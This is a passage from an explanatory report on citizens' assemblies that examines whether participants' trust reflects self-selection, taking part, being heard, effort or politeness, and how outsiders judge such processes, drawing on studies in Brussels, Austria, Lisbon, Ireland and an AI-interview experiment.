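The panel's members responded to nearly the same statements. In *Make Your Brussels Mobility citizen panel*, Cluytens, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2021) report that 37 of the 40 members filled in a questionnaire before the panel began and 25 did so after it ended.

| Statement | Volunteers who missed out | Members beforehand | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
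| Members don't pay attention to what others say | 42% agreed, 26% disagreed | A large majority disagreed | A large majority disagreed, but 6 of 25 reported little attention |
| Members focus on their own interests, not the common good | 48% agreed, 22% disagreed | The largest group was unsure | The largest group disagreed |
| It is difficult or impossible to find solutions everyone accepts | 61% agreed, 15% disagreed | Expected more difficulty | Found less difficulty than expected |

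Members' answers about self-interest and reaching agreement changed as one would expect if taking part improves people's opinion of a process. They arrived unsure whether the others would put the common good first, and afterwards most of those who gave an opinion thought the others had. They also found it easier to reach agreement than they had expected.

Most members, however, already expected the others to listen before the panel met, so something other than taking part must explain much of the gap on this question between members and the volunteers who did not get a place. Winning a place may have made people optimistic, or losing one may have made them cynical. Members may also have been more generous because they were predicting the behaviour of a group that included themselves.

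The quotas in the second draw also left the two groups with different levels of education. Only 38% of the panel's members had higher education, compared with 88% of the unselected volunteers who answered the survey. Nine of the original volunteers had only primary education. Five of them joined the panel, and only one of the other four answered the survey, which is too few to represent everyone in Brussels with that level of schooling, even with statistical adjustment.

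Taking part did not improve every opinion. Members found a narrower range of views on the panel than they had expected. Both before and after taking part, they were divided on whether parliaments should include citizens chosen by lot, an idea that nearly two-thirds of the volunteers who were not selected supported.

All of this is less certain because 15 members did not answer the second questionnaire. Six of the 25 who did answer, or 24%, reported little listening. If none of the missing members agreed with them, the figure for the whole panel would be 15%. If all of them agreed, it would be just over half, higher than the 42% among volunteers who missed out. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between the two groups on this question could still be large or zero. Cluytens and colleagues also warn that different people may have answered the two questionnaires, so a change in the totals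 may not mean that any individual changed their mind.

### Splitting the difference

An example with invented numbers shows how a better survey could separate the two explanations. Suppose researchers ask people to rate the fairness of a process from 0 to 10. The public gives it 4.9 on average, volunteers who missed out give it 6.1, and participants give it 8.2. The difference between participants and the public is 3.3 points, which splits as follows:

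- **Volunteering:** 6.1 − 4.9 = 1.2 points. Neither group took part, so this is the difference between people who wanted to and people in general.
- **Taking part:** 8.2 − 6.1 = 2.1 points. Both groups volunteered, so this is the difference that the experience appears to have made.

The two parts always add up to the total, but whether they measure what their labels suggest depends on who answered. Suppose a fifth of the people selected dropped out and would have rated the process 5 if asked. The average for everyone selected is then 0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 5, or about 7.6, and the part due to taking part shrinks from 2.1 to about 1.5. The researchers should include the dropouts because the draw made the selected and unselected groups comparable as whole groups, and they are no longer comparable if unhappy people leave one of them. The correction could be larger at the G1000, where about 30% of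 those who had confirmed never arrived.

Losing the draw may also make people judge the process more harshly. In their French chapter, Devillers and colleagues suggest that frustration may have inflated the share of negative answers in Brussels. If so, volunteers who missed out rate the process lower than participants would have without the experience, and comparing the two groups overstates the effect of taking part. In the invented example, suppose that disappointment lowered the unselected volunteers' rating from 6.6 to 6.1. Volunteering should then account for 1.7 points instead of 1.2, and taking part for 1.6 instead of 2.1.

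| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Due to volunteering | Due to taking part |
|---|---|---|
| No dropouts, no disappointment | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| A fifth drop out and would have answered 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Losing the draw lowers ratings by 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With both corrections, taking part explains less of the difference than volunteering does, although the original survey suggested the reverse. The corrections in this example are guesses, but ignoring dropouts and disappointment amounts to assuming that both corrections are zero.

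In Brussels, 74% of the volunteers who missed out and answered a survey said they would accept another invitation, and only 3% said they would not, which doesn't suggest much bitterness. But 127 of the 336 never answered, and volunteers who were annoyed may have been less likely to respond.

Taking part raised ratings by 2.1 points among people who wanted to be there, but it might not affect everyone equally. The retired man who feared ridicule might have gained nothing. We therefore can't assume that the public's average rating would rise from 4.9 to 7.0 if everyone took part.

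### Two lotteries in practice

Researchers in Austria have made this kind of split with real data. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn initiated the Good Council for Redistribution, a citizens' assembly whose 50 members met over six weekends to discuss the distribution of wealth and decide how to give away €25 million. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared the members with 305 volunteers who did not get a place and with 1,002 Austrian residents who answered a survey.

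Only 14% of the unselected volunteers could correctly place the share of Austria's wealth that the richest 1% own, and membership of the council raised this figure by about 31 percentage points. Membership made no difference to support for taxes on wealth and inheritance, which averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 among the unselected volunteers. The volunteers already favoured redistribution more than the Austrian public did, so a simple comparison of members with the public could have made it look as though the council had persuaded people who in fact agreed before they arrived.

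This happened even though the organisers had matched the council closely to the population on 35 social and attitudinal categories. They had also used a selection method that aims to make volunteers' chances of being chosen as equal as the quotas allow.

The study's six main outcomes do not include how legitimate people thought the council was, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the gap in perceived legitimacy comes from taking part. The results do show that people can learn a great deal at an assembly without becoming more favourable in other ways. Members scored slightly lower than unselected volunteers (by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) on political efficacy, the belief that one can understand politics and have some influence on it. Disslbacher and colleagues suggest that an assembly with a formal mandate might have done better, since this one was private and had no ties to political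 institutions.

Evidence from Lisbon's government-run citizens' assembly is consistent with that suggestion. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* used the random selection of members as a natural experiment. Two full days of discussion strengthened members' belief that their voice matters in politics, and an exploratory analysis also found an increase in trust. The results held across two editions of the assembly. This is better evidence than a satisfaction questionnaire could provide that taking part can change how people see a political process, although trust is not quite the same as perceived legitimacy.

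Lisbon's organisers did not balance the draw by social group, and according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*, members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. A draw without quotas suits researchers, because only chance separates the people who get a place from those who don't, but it is worse for organisers who want the assembly to look like the city. Quotas help those organisers but make the draw less useful to researchers, as the Brussels panel shows.

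### A study that would settle the matter

To find out how much of the gap in perceived legitimacy comes from taking part, a study would need to combine several features that existing studies have only in part:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public before the process begins, and ask the volunteers the same questions before they know whether they have a place.
2. Organisers hold a lottery among the volunteers. If they use quotas, they draw at random within each category, and researchers compare members only with unselected volunteers of the same kind.
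3. When the process ends, everyone reads the same short account of it and answers the same questions about its fairness and whether its decisions deserve acceptance. The "don't know" option is the same for everyone.
4. Researchers pursue the people who dropped out as persistently as those who stayed, and count them with the group to which the lottery assigned them.

Without the lottery, a control group such as the one in Meta's forum can separate the effect of taking part only if its members were just as willing to take part. A survey before the first meeting also matters, as the Brussels answers about listening show. If participants already think better of the process than other volunteers do at that point, the meetings did not cause the difference.

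Following up every participant is hard. The Good Council's members received €1,200 for each weekend, yet the share who completed the survey fell from 94% before the council began to 78% immediately afterwards and 56% eight months later. Only 305 of the 1,374 volunteers who missed out on a place agreed to join the study as a comparison group, so everyone in that group had volunteered twice, first for the council and then for the study.

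Researchers could also use the early survey to check for disappointment, by seeing whether the losers' opinions fell after the draw. Disslbacher and colleagues had to assume that losing had no effect, which they considered plausible. A stronger test would promise a random half of the losers a place at a later event. If they rated the process higher than the other losers did, disappointment among the losers would explain at least part of the apparent effect of taking part.

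A panel of 40 or 50 people is also too small to measure anything but a large effect, so researchers would have to ask several panels the same questions and combine the answers.

Even then, the study would measure the effect only on people willing to volunteer. Organisers could learn something about the others by randomly varying how much they offer to pay. The three Belgian events in Jacquet's study paid nothing and about 3% of those invited said yes, whereas about 14% of those invited to the Good Council, which paid a fee, registered an interest. The prospect of giving away €25 million may have attracted them as much as the fee did. If higher pay brings in more reluctant people, researchers could check whether taking part improves their opinion of the process as much as it does for people who would have come unpaid.

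## Why would taking part raise trust?

Two days of discussion seem to have raised trust in politics among members of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, but it is hard to say why. Members may have seen that the process was careful and reasonably concluded that they could trust it. They may also have enjoyed the company, or felt that it would be rude to complain. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things, and some give outsiders a much better reason than others to share the members' trust.

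### Being heard

People judge a procedure fairer when they can express a view, even if doing so changes nothing. Psychologists call this the voice effect. People might value speaking because it gives them some control over the decision, or because it shows that the person in charge takes them seriously. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case in which speaking can't affect the result.

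Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome, in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter gave 179 students a task and set a target for how much work they should do. Some students gave their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still judged it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of control explained only part of why speaking made the procedure seem fairer.

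If assemblies work the same way, participants will give a process some credit for letting them talk even when the decision is already made.

*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two further studies, in which people appraised their own written assignments. The researchers randomly varied how much influence they promised this appraisal would have on the final evaluation. People who appreciated the chance to give their view tended to judge the evaluation more just. This is only a correlation, and people who already think a procedure is just may appreciate having had a say in it more.

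Studies of courts and politics find that people's sense of whether a procedure was fair affects their opinion of the authority in charge more strongly than their opinion of a particular decision. Trust in the authority is what an AI developer would hope to gain by consulting the public. But most of this research compares people who had a say with people who had none, while assembly members also meet each other and see some of how the group reaches its decision.

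### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separately tested how having a say and seeing other people's views affect "losers' consent", the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. They recruited 181 paid online workers in the United States, with a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each person voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. After every vote, participants saw a result that went against their choice.

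About half of these people had done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system, which asked about their lives and then about their experiences and opinions on the three topics.

Before learning each result, about half saw a display of what the interviewees had said. It showed each interviewee as a figure on a chart, positioned by a language model's estimates of how far that person would support the proposal and how relevant their experiences were. The display directed viewers to three people: a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between. Viewers could read a short biography of each, hear recorded clips from the interview and guess how the person would vote. On average, they looked at four people's profiles and listened to about six minutes of audio.

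Some people had both the interview and the display, some had one of them, and some only voted. The table compares each group with the people who only voted, in standard deviations, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, income, political orientation and initial opinions.

| What people did | Number of people | Trust in the process | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted only | 47 | 0 | 0 |
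| Interview and vote | 48 | +0.19 | +0.51 |
| Display and vote | 44 | +0.71 | +0.29 |
| Interview, display and vote | 42 | +0.37 | +0.60 |

Each figure in the last row is the sum of the interview's effect, the display's effect, and their interaction, which is how much one changes the effect of the other. For trust, the interaction was −0.53, so the total is 0.19 + 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.37. The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not taken the interview and by 0.18 among those who had.

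The interview made people feel heard without significantly raising their trust. People who had taken the interview rated their agreement with "I felt heard during this process" about two points higher, probably on a seven-point scale. If feeling heard reliably produced trust, an increase that large should have raised trust noticeably. The true effect on trust could still be moderate, since the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.50. An unfavourable result may also have cancelled some of the interview's benefit. One person who had taken the interview told the researchers that a result in their favour would have meant "they must have listened", and that they would not have felt heard after a defeat.

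Fulay and colleagues suggest that the display did less for interviewees because they felt more invested and resented losing more. If so, asking people for a lot of input and then deciding against them could undo some of the goodwill that openness creates. But other explanations are possible. For example, some interviewees were unsure whether anyone had looked at their profile, a worry that people without a profile could not have. This difference between the groups is also less certain than the effect of the display itself. Its p-value was 0.04 in a study with many outcomes, and it was not significant at the 5% level on any of the three individual trust questions after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

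The display's effect on trust is better supported, though its size is imprecise. The 90% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.01, and the more common 95% interval would be about 0.35 to 1.07. The interview's effect is also harder to judge because the researchers invited people who had taken the interview a week earlier back for the voting stage, but recruited new people for the other groups. Those willing to return may have differed from the newcomers, a small case of self-selection.

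Everyone in the experiment voted, so even the least involved group weren't fully outsiders. The decisions were simulated and had no effect on anyone's wages. Because everyone lost, the results don't show how the interview or the display would affect people who got their way.

### Seeing how the process works

Participants see some of how the group reached its decision, while the public usually learns only the result. Seeing the process should raise participants' trust if the process is sound and lower it if the process is bad. It should have the same effect on people who never took part, provided they can see the same things.

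The findings on the display fit this explanation fairly well. People who saw it reported a better understanding of how the decisions were made (by 0.77 standard deviations), and the effect was largest for those who had been less involved. One of them valued seeing how people had voted because "usually you don't get to see, you only know the outcome". Among people who took the interview but did not see the display, many described the system as a black box, and one suspected that it was "rigged".

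That suspicion was correct. Fulay and colleagues had fixed each result to oppose the person's vote, so that everyone lost. The interviewees and their recordings were real, but the researchers chose which ones to show each person so that the crowd matched the result. Someone who voted for the $30 minimum wage saw a group whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while someone who voted against it saw a group averaging 63.

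The display nevertheless raised agreement with the statement "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, then heard their own voice in the display and concluded that it showed genuine participants. They were right about the participants, but hearing their own voice was not evidence that the percentages were real.

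The researchers had a good reason to fix the results, since they wanted to study people who had lost. Their method also shows that people can see much of a process and come to trust it more while knowing nothing about the step that decides the outcome. Public exercises run by AI developers limit what participants see in a similar way. The people who ranked answers for OpenAI saw the ranking screen, but not the internal review in which the company chose which proposals to adopt.

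Participants do notice some faults. Some G1000 participants complained when the organisers lost their ideas, and a few members of the Brussels transport panel reported poor listening. These complaints make other participants' praise more informative, because they show that people at these events will criticise faults they can see.

It is less clear what people need to see for their trust to rise. Reading that a panel had met for four days or consulted experts did not raise Californians' trust in mini-publics. The display may have worked better because people could hear others explain themselves, or because it showed how opinion was divided. The experiment tested the chart, biographies and recordings together, so their separate effects are unknown.

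### Changing one's mind

People tend to think better of a decision they agree with. If discussion brings members' views closer together, fewer of them disagree with the final recommendations, and the average rating can rise even though nobody has become more impressed with the procedure.

Suppose a panel has 20 members. Those who agree with its recommendation rate the process 8 out of 10, and those who disagree rate it 5. If 11 members agree, the average rating is (11 × 8 + 9 × 5) ÷ 20 = 6.65. If five of those who disagree change their minds during the discussion, 16 members agree and the average becomes (16 × 8 + 4 × 5) ÷ 20 = 7.4. The average rises by 0.75 because fewer members disagree with the recommendation.

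This explanation predicts that trust will rise only where opinions move, and that members who lose the final vote will be much less impressed than those who win it. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues contradicts the first prediction. Its display had no significant effect on support for the three policies, and everyone was on the losing side throughout, yet trust went up. People said their views had shifted a little, but their answers before and after show no significant change in support. So trust can rise without a change of mind, though changing their minds may still add to people's trust in an assembly that spends months on one question.

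Evidence from real mini-publics is consistent with this. At 15 Citizens' Initiative Reviews held between 2010 and 2018, members' opinions of the process were strongly related to their opinions of the outcome, and less strongly to whether they had changed their minds. In *Internal dynamics at work*, a chapter on what happens inside citizens' assemblies, Lindell argues that good deliberation should help people gain knowledge and confront different perspectives, which they can do without changing their opinions.

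People also don't need agreement to enjoy a discussion. Gronlund, Herne and Strandberg examined two experiments in which small groups discussed nuclear power and immigration. Participants found the discussions pleasant on the whole, and strong disagreement reduced their satisfaction in only one of the two experiments. When more than 2,000 Californians discussed health care reform in groups of about ten, those in moderately mixed groups were more satisfied than those in like-minded or sharply divided ones. If people mainly wanted others to agree with them, the like-minded groups should have been the most satisfied.

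Ratings from members who lost the final vote would better test whether members praise a process because they agree with its result. British Columbia's assembly is little use for this because only seven of its members voted against the recommendation. The panels in Oregon and California, which split 12 to 8, would be more informative. If the eight in the minority praised the process nearly as much as the twelve in the majority, agreement with the result could not explain much of the praise.

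### Justifying the effort

Members of the Good Council gave up six weekends, so they would find it uncomfortable to conclude that the event had been a waste of time. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people dislike having two thoughts that clash, such as "I worked hard for this" and "this was worthless", and adjust one of them. Members can't easily deny that they worked hard, so they may decide that the event was worthwhile.

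The classic test is Aronson and Mills's 1959 study, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*. Members of clubs with harsh initiations may like their clubs more because only keen people put up with the initiation. To rule out this self-selection, Aronson and Mills randomly assigned 63 female college students to three conditions. Each woman had agreed to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third of them had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read a few mild words about sex, and the rest had no test to pass.

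All of them then listened over headphones to what they believed was the group's discussion. It was actually a recording about sexual behaviour in animals, which the researchers had made as dull as they could, with speakers who mumbled and contradicted themselves. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Ratings averaged about 11.5 among those who had taken the embarrassing test and 10.1 among those who had taken the mild one. Women who had taken no test gave ratings close to those of the mild-test group.

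This predicts that assembly members will rate the process higher when they have to work harder, particularly if they are unpaid and free to leave. That is awkward for organisers, because members have more to justify after a bad event than after a good one, so a bad event could also raise ratings.

The result has held up in some laboratory studies. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, changed the procedure to rule out other explanations and still found the effect. Kamau, in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people, rewarded about half of them for completing the task, and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people received the reward. Dissonance theory predicts that rewards matter, because they give people another reason for having completed the task. The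 Good Council paid its members, so they had less need to persuade themselves that the weekends were worthwhile.

Studies of real groups have been much less supportive. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations, one with a severe initiation and one with a milder programme. The severe initiation kept newcomers at a campsite for a week with little sleep and food, made them dig ditches, and later subjected them to evenings at which older members could humiliate them. Newcomers did not like their group more after the severe initiation, and those in a more depressed mood liked it less. The organisations also differed in size, politics and whether they admitted men, so the study could not isolate the effect of severity.

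Cimino and Thomas followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's induction for *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022) and found little support for the idea that harsh treatment binds a group together. The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) quotes Cimino as saying severity had only slight positive relationships with solidarity, which were "dwarfed" by how much fun the recruits were having.

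Another classic test of dissonance theory is also in doubt. In this test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will shift more if they feel free to refuse. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in how much opinions shifted between people with more and less choice. This weakens the case for the theory in general, but it doesn't show that Aronson and Mills were wrong about effort, because only one kind of dissonance experiment was tested.

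Effort may raise or lower how much people value something, depending on how much control they feel they have. *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024) found that people who felt in control valued a reward more after high effort than after low effort, and the reverse was true for people who felt little control. An assembly member who helps shape the agenda might therefore value the work more, and one who feels pushed through a timetable might resent it. Effort justification probably raises participants' ratings somewhat in some assemblies, but the field studies suggest it is a small part of the explanation.

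### Coming to like the other members

In the Dutch study, newcomers who often stopped to chat with others liked their group somewhat more (a correlation of 0.24), while the correlation between the severity of the initiation and liking was close to zero. Lodewijkx and Syroit suggest that any initiation, harsh or mild, puts newcomers in a shared situation with plenty of chances to enjoy one another's company. Members of an assembly also eat together, work at the same tables and have a common task, and the resulting warmth may improve their opinion of the process.

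If this were the whole explanation, trust would depend on how much members enjoyed each other's company, and people who only watched from a distance would gain little. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues gives mixed support. People who saw the display felt more connected to the interviewees (by 0.82 standard deviations) but were no more willing to interact with them. One said that hearing a stranger's story created no connection, and another came to understand a person's reasons but still disagreed with them. Trust still rose, so it does not seem to require friendship.

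People who saw the display also thought the interviewees more rational and more worthy of respect, each by 0.58. In the follow-up interviews, several gave more respect to speakers who addressed the other side's arguments or reasoned about people other than themselves, and less to those who only told a sad story. These are judgments about how well people were reasoning, and an assembly member can make them in much more depth over several weekends. Many voters in British Columbia wanted to know whether the assembly's members were ordinary people who had the public interest in mind, and someone who had worked with those members could help answer that.

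This kind of respect is hard to separate from affection in a survey. Asking members whether they enjoyed one another's company measures affection fairly directly, while asking whether someone whose views they disliked had argued honestly comes closer to measuring their judgment of the process.

### Politeness to the organisers

Participants may also rate the event higher than they think it deserves. The organisers have worked hard, paid for train tickets or meals, and may be in the room as people fill in the questionnaire. At the G1000, the evaluators had also helped to run the event.

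If politeness strongly affects ratings, they should fall when an independent body asks the questions anonymously some months later. Participants should also rate people more generously than procedures. Aronson and Mills found a hint of this second pattern. The embarrassing test made a larger difference to ratings of the discussion than to ratings of the women taking part in it. Aronson and Mills suggested that women in the other two groups might have inflated their ratings of the speakers to avoid criticising fellow students, but also offered another explanation.

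Politeness probably doesn't explain the display's effect. The same researchers surveyed all the groups, so a general wish to please them would have raised everyone's ratings. People who used an elaborate new tool might have guessed that its makers hoped they would like it. But those who saw the display were also less likely to say they would hesitate to rely on the process for other issues, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain the result. One person who had only voted was also willing to complain, telling the researchers that the process had felt like "some bull".

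The size of the effect for assemblies is unknown because none of the evaluations described so far varied who asked the questions. Organisers could test this cheaply by sending half the participants a questionnaire under their own name and the other half the same questionnaire from a university not involved in the event.

### What participants' praise is worth to others

For each of these explanations, an outsider can ask whether participants would have praised a badly run process too. If they would, their praise is weak evidence that the process was run well, even if it is sincere.

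| Reason for trust | What participants could learn | When it would also produce praise for a bad process |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the process works | Whether the steps they see are sound | When organisers hide or stage the important steps |
| Being heard | Whether organisers gave them a chance to speak | When organisers listen politely and ignore them |
| Changing one's mind | Whether there are good arguments for the result | When one-sided information persuaded them |
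| Liking other members | Whether members are reasonable and listen | When the company is pleasant |
| Justifying the effort | Nothing about the process | Whenever the work is hard, and especially if it seems pointless |
| Politeness | Nothing about the process | Whenever people want to please the organisers |

Seeing how the process works provides the best evidence, while effort and politeness only bias the ratings. The other three factors can provide either evidence or bias. For example, a member who changes their mind after hearing strong arguments has learned something about the recommendation. But if they then rate the procedure as fairer only because they now like its result, that part of their rating is biased.

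Being heard is a special case because it can give participants a good reason for trust that outsiders don't share. The students who spoke after the experimenter had set their target may have thought, reasonably, that a person who asks for your opinion treats you better than one who doesn't. Outsiders were not asked, and can't feel heard just because participants were.

A rough calculation shows how much bias can weaken praise as evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks a process has a 50% chance of being sound, then hears one randomly chosen participant praise it. If 90% of participants would praise a sound process and 30% would praise an unsound one, the probability that it is sound rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Now suppose good company and politeness raise those shares to 95% and 85%. More participants praise the process, but hearing one of them do so raises the probability only to 0.95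 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

Surveying a thousand participants would help an outsider only if the outsider knew roughly how many people praise a bad process. Nobody has measured this for citizens' assemblies, and measuring it would be hard without deliberately running some bad ones. The fixed votes in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues come closest, and in that experiment people who saw more of the process trusted the result more.

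Organisers can still get more useful answers from participants by asking about things they could observe. A participant knows whether the facilitator cut people off, whether both sides presented evidence, and whether the final text matches what the group agreed. An AI developer could add to what participants can observe by letting some of them watch its staff decide which proposals to adopt and then publish their own account.

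## What do outsiders base their judgment on?

Outsiders can't watch the facilitators at work or get to know the members, so they judge a process from a few facts, if they have any: who took part, how much power the group had, whether anyone acted on its advice, and what it recommended. Researchers have tested each of these in survey experiments. Outsiders think less of a process when politicians ignore the group's advice, and they are wary of letting the group make binding decisions. The way organisers choose the members has a much less consistent effect.

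### How the experiments work

In a scenario experiment, each respondent reads one randomly chosen account of a decision, much as the Californians read different descriptions of their panel. If readers of one version rate the decision's fairness at 5.9 out of 10 and readers of another rate it at 4.7, then what differs between the versions changes the rating by about 1.2 points.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees pairs of invented assemblies, described by randomly chosen features such as size, recruitment method and powers. To find the effect of choosing members at random, researchers take the average rating of assemblies that did so and subtract the average rating of those with self-selected members. The other features vary at random in both groups, so their effects should cancel out.

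Several of the researchers asked respondents for their opinion of a policy, then described a decision that went against that opinion. This put every respondent on the losing side, as in Fulay and colleagues' experiment with AI interviews. People who get the decision they want tend to accept it however politicians reached it, so a good procedure makes more difference to people who don't.

### Acting on the recommendations

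Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens to judge an invented decision about a universal basic income, which would pay every adult €200 a week, replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. In some versions parliament decided alone, while in others it followed or overruled a citizens' assembly's recommendation. Half the respondents read versions in which the final decision was made by referendum instead of by parliament. All respondents learned that the decision had gone against their own view.

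The published results imply these average ratings of how fair the process was, from 0 to 10:

| | Parliament decided | A referendum decided |
|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Final decision followed the assembly | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Final decision overruled the assembly | 5.0 | 6.9 |

An assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points when the final decision followed its recommendation and by 0.45 points when it did not. Respondents' willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.58 points when it followed the recommendation and by 0.14 points when it did not, though the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

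In every case, parliament decided against the respondent, so an assembly whose advice it followed had also recommended against the respondent, while an assembly it overruled had taken the respondent's side. People therefore thought the process fairer when the assembly and parliament both disagreed with them than when the assembly agreed with them and parliament overruled it. This is hard to explain if outsiders care only whether an assembly reaches the answer they want. People may dislike seeing an assembly ignored, or they may feel a loss more keenly after learning that citizens who had studied the question agreed with them. The study's design cannot separate these two explanations for the lower rating.

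A referendum without an assembly raised perceived fairness by 1.6 points, more than an assembly did. Outsiders seem to care more about everyone getting a vote than about a few people chosen by lot deliberating.

Germann and colleagues also conclude that it makes no difference whether politicians or voters overrule an assembly, based on comparing an overruled assembly with no assembly at all. Their table suggests a different answer when an overruled assembly is compared with one whose recommendations were followed. Parliament's refusal lowered perceived legitimacy by 0.9 points, while the voters' refusal lowered it by less than 0.1. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in a hundred. People might plausibly resent a refusal by politicians more than one by their fellow voters, but this needs a direct test before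 anyone relies on it.

Involving an assembly had benefits mainly among people with little trust in politicians. These are the people governments most hope to reach with assemblies, and presumably the quickest to notice when a government ignores the result.

Holding an assembly and then ignoring its recommendations may even reduce political support. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, described a mini-public on transport to 3,102 people in Belgium. Depending on the version they read, the government adopted all, some or none of the recommendations it had requested. Other respondents read about similar decisions that the government made without consulting a mini-public. Compared with not consulting one, adopting all the recommendations raised political support and ignoring them lowered it.

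The Irish experiment showed no such backfire. One likely reason is that Van Dijk and Lefevere asked people to judge the government as well as the process and the result, and a government that requests advice and then disregards it can look insincere. The Irish respondents rated only the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision. The Irish estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a small loss. When parliament overruled the assembly, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on acceptance ran from about −0.4 to +0.5 points. Together, the two experiments suggest that an assembly adds little to the perceived legitimacy of a decision if it is ignored, and that ignoring it may make the government seem less legitimate.

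Governments rarely ignore all of a mini-public's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. Individual cases can still be very disappointing. According to Germann and colleagues, the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and watered down or changed another 37%.

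Doubt about an assembly's impact was also one of the reasons people gave Jacquet for turning down an invitation. So this doubt seems to keep some people from attending and to lower the assembly's standing among those who only read about it.

### Advice or binding power

Outsiders want politicians to take an assembly's advice, but most do not want the assembly to have the final word. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* (Goldberg, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment with 167 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them in the social sciences. Each student compared 12 pairs of assemblies and rated how justified each assembly was, from 1 to 7. The students most liked assemblies that sent recommendations to officials and politicians for further work, followed by those that put their proposal to a referendum. They liked assemblies with binding powers least.

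About half the students also read arguments for and against the features. These students rated assemblies more highly overall than the others did, and preferred advisory assemblies to binding ones even more clearly.

Students are an odd sample of the general public, and over half of these students already knew about such forums. But Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, found the same reluctance when they ran identical experiments in the United States, where political trust is low, Ireland, which has a lot of experience of mini-publics, and Finland, where political trust is high. The results were almost the same in all three countries. People found mini-publics moderately attractive, resisted giving them binding powers, and wanted extra safeguards such as a large membership or a clear majority behind each recommendation.

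Fewer than 5% of respondents had taken part in a mini-public, and those who had were more open to powerful mini-publics than the rest. This is one of the few comparisons in which participants and outsiders answered the same questions, but the participants had chosen to take part, which may explain some of the difference. People who distrusted politicians but trusted their fellow citizens were also more open. Both groups were still opposed, but less so than other respondents. Most respondents wanted mini-publics to advise elected bodies or work beside them.

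People object when politicians overrule an assembly, but they also object to rules that would prevent it. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that asking about uptake produces a "knee-jerk" reaction, because hardly anyone will say that politicians should dismiss what citizens tell them. The two views are also compatible, since a person can expect politicians to follow good advice in most cases and still want someone in charge whom voters can remove. This would fit the lukewarm support that Pilet and colleagues found in 15 European countries, where they asked about groups that would decide instead of politicians.

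### Who took part

A second Irish experiment, in late 2022, used the same basic income proposal to test whether the make-up of an assembly matters. All 1,308 respondents again read that parliament had decided against their view, and in every version with an assembly, its recommendation matched parliament's decision. Some read that the assembly closely mirrored the population. Others saw figures showing that university graduates, or people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income, were overrepresented by either 5 or 20 percentage points.

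| What respondents read about the assembly | Change in fairness, compared with parliament alone (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| It closely mirrored the population | +1.7 |
| It had 5 percentage points too many graduates | +0.9 |
| It had 5 percentage points too many people from the other side | +0.8 |
| It had 20 percentage points too many people from the other side | −0.1 |

A small imbalance in the membership halved the benefit of having an assembly, and a large surplus of opponents eliminated that benefit. A 20-point surplus of graduates lowered ratings slightly more than a 5-point surplus, but the difference could be due to chance. Graduates objected to a surplus of graduates about as much as everyone else did, so people weren't simply hoping for more members like themselves.

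Respondents were rating assemblies lower for imbalances that are hard to avoid. Suppose half the population supports basic income, and organisers draw 100 people at random, all of whom turn up. The share of supporters in the assembly will be off by at least 5 percentage points more than a third of the time. With a panel of 40, like the one in Brussels, it will be off by that much nearly two times in three. Quotas could prevent this, but few organisers set them for opinions on the question itself.

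The figures may also have seemed more important than they would in ordinary life. Respondents read that the other side had extra seats, then that the assembly had sided against them. The extra seats gave them an easy explanation for losing, even though 5 extra people in 100 would rarely change the result.

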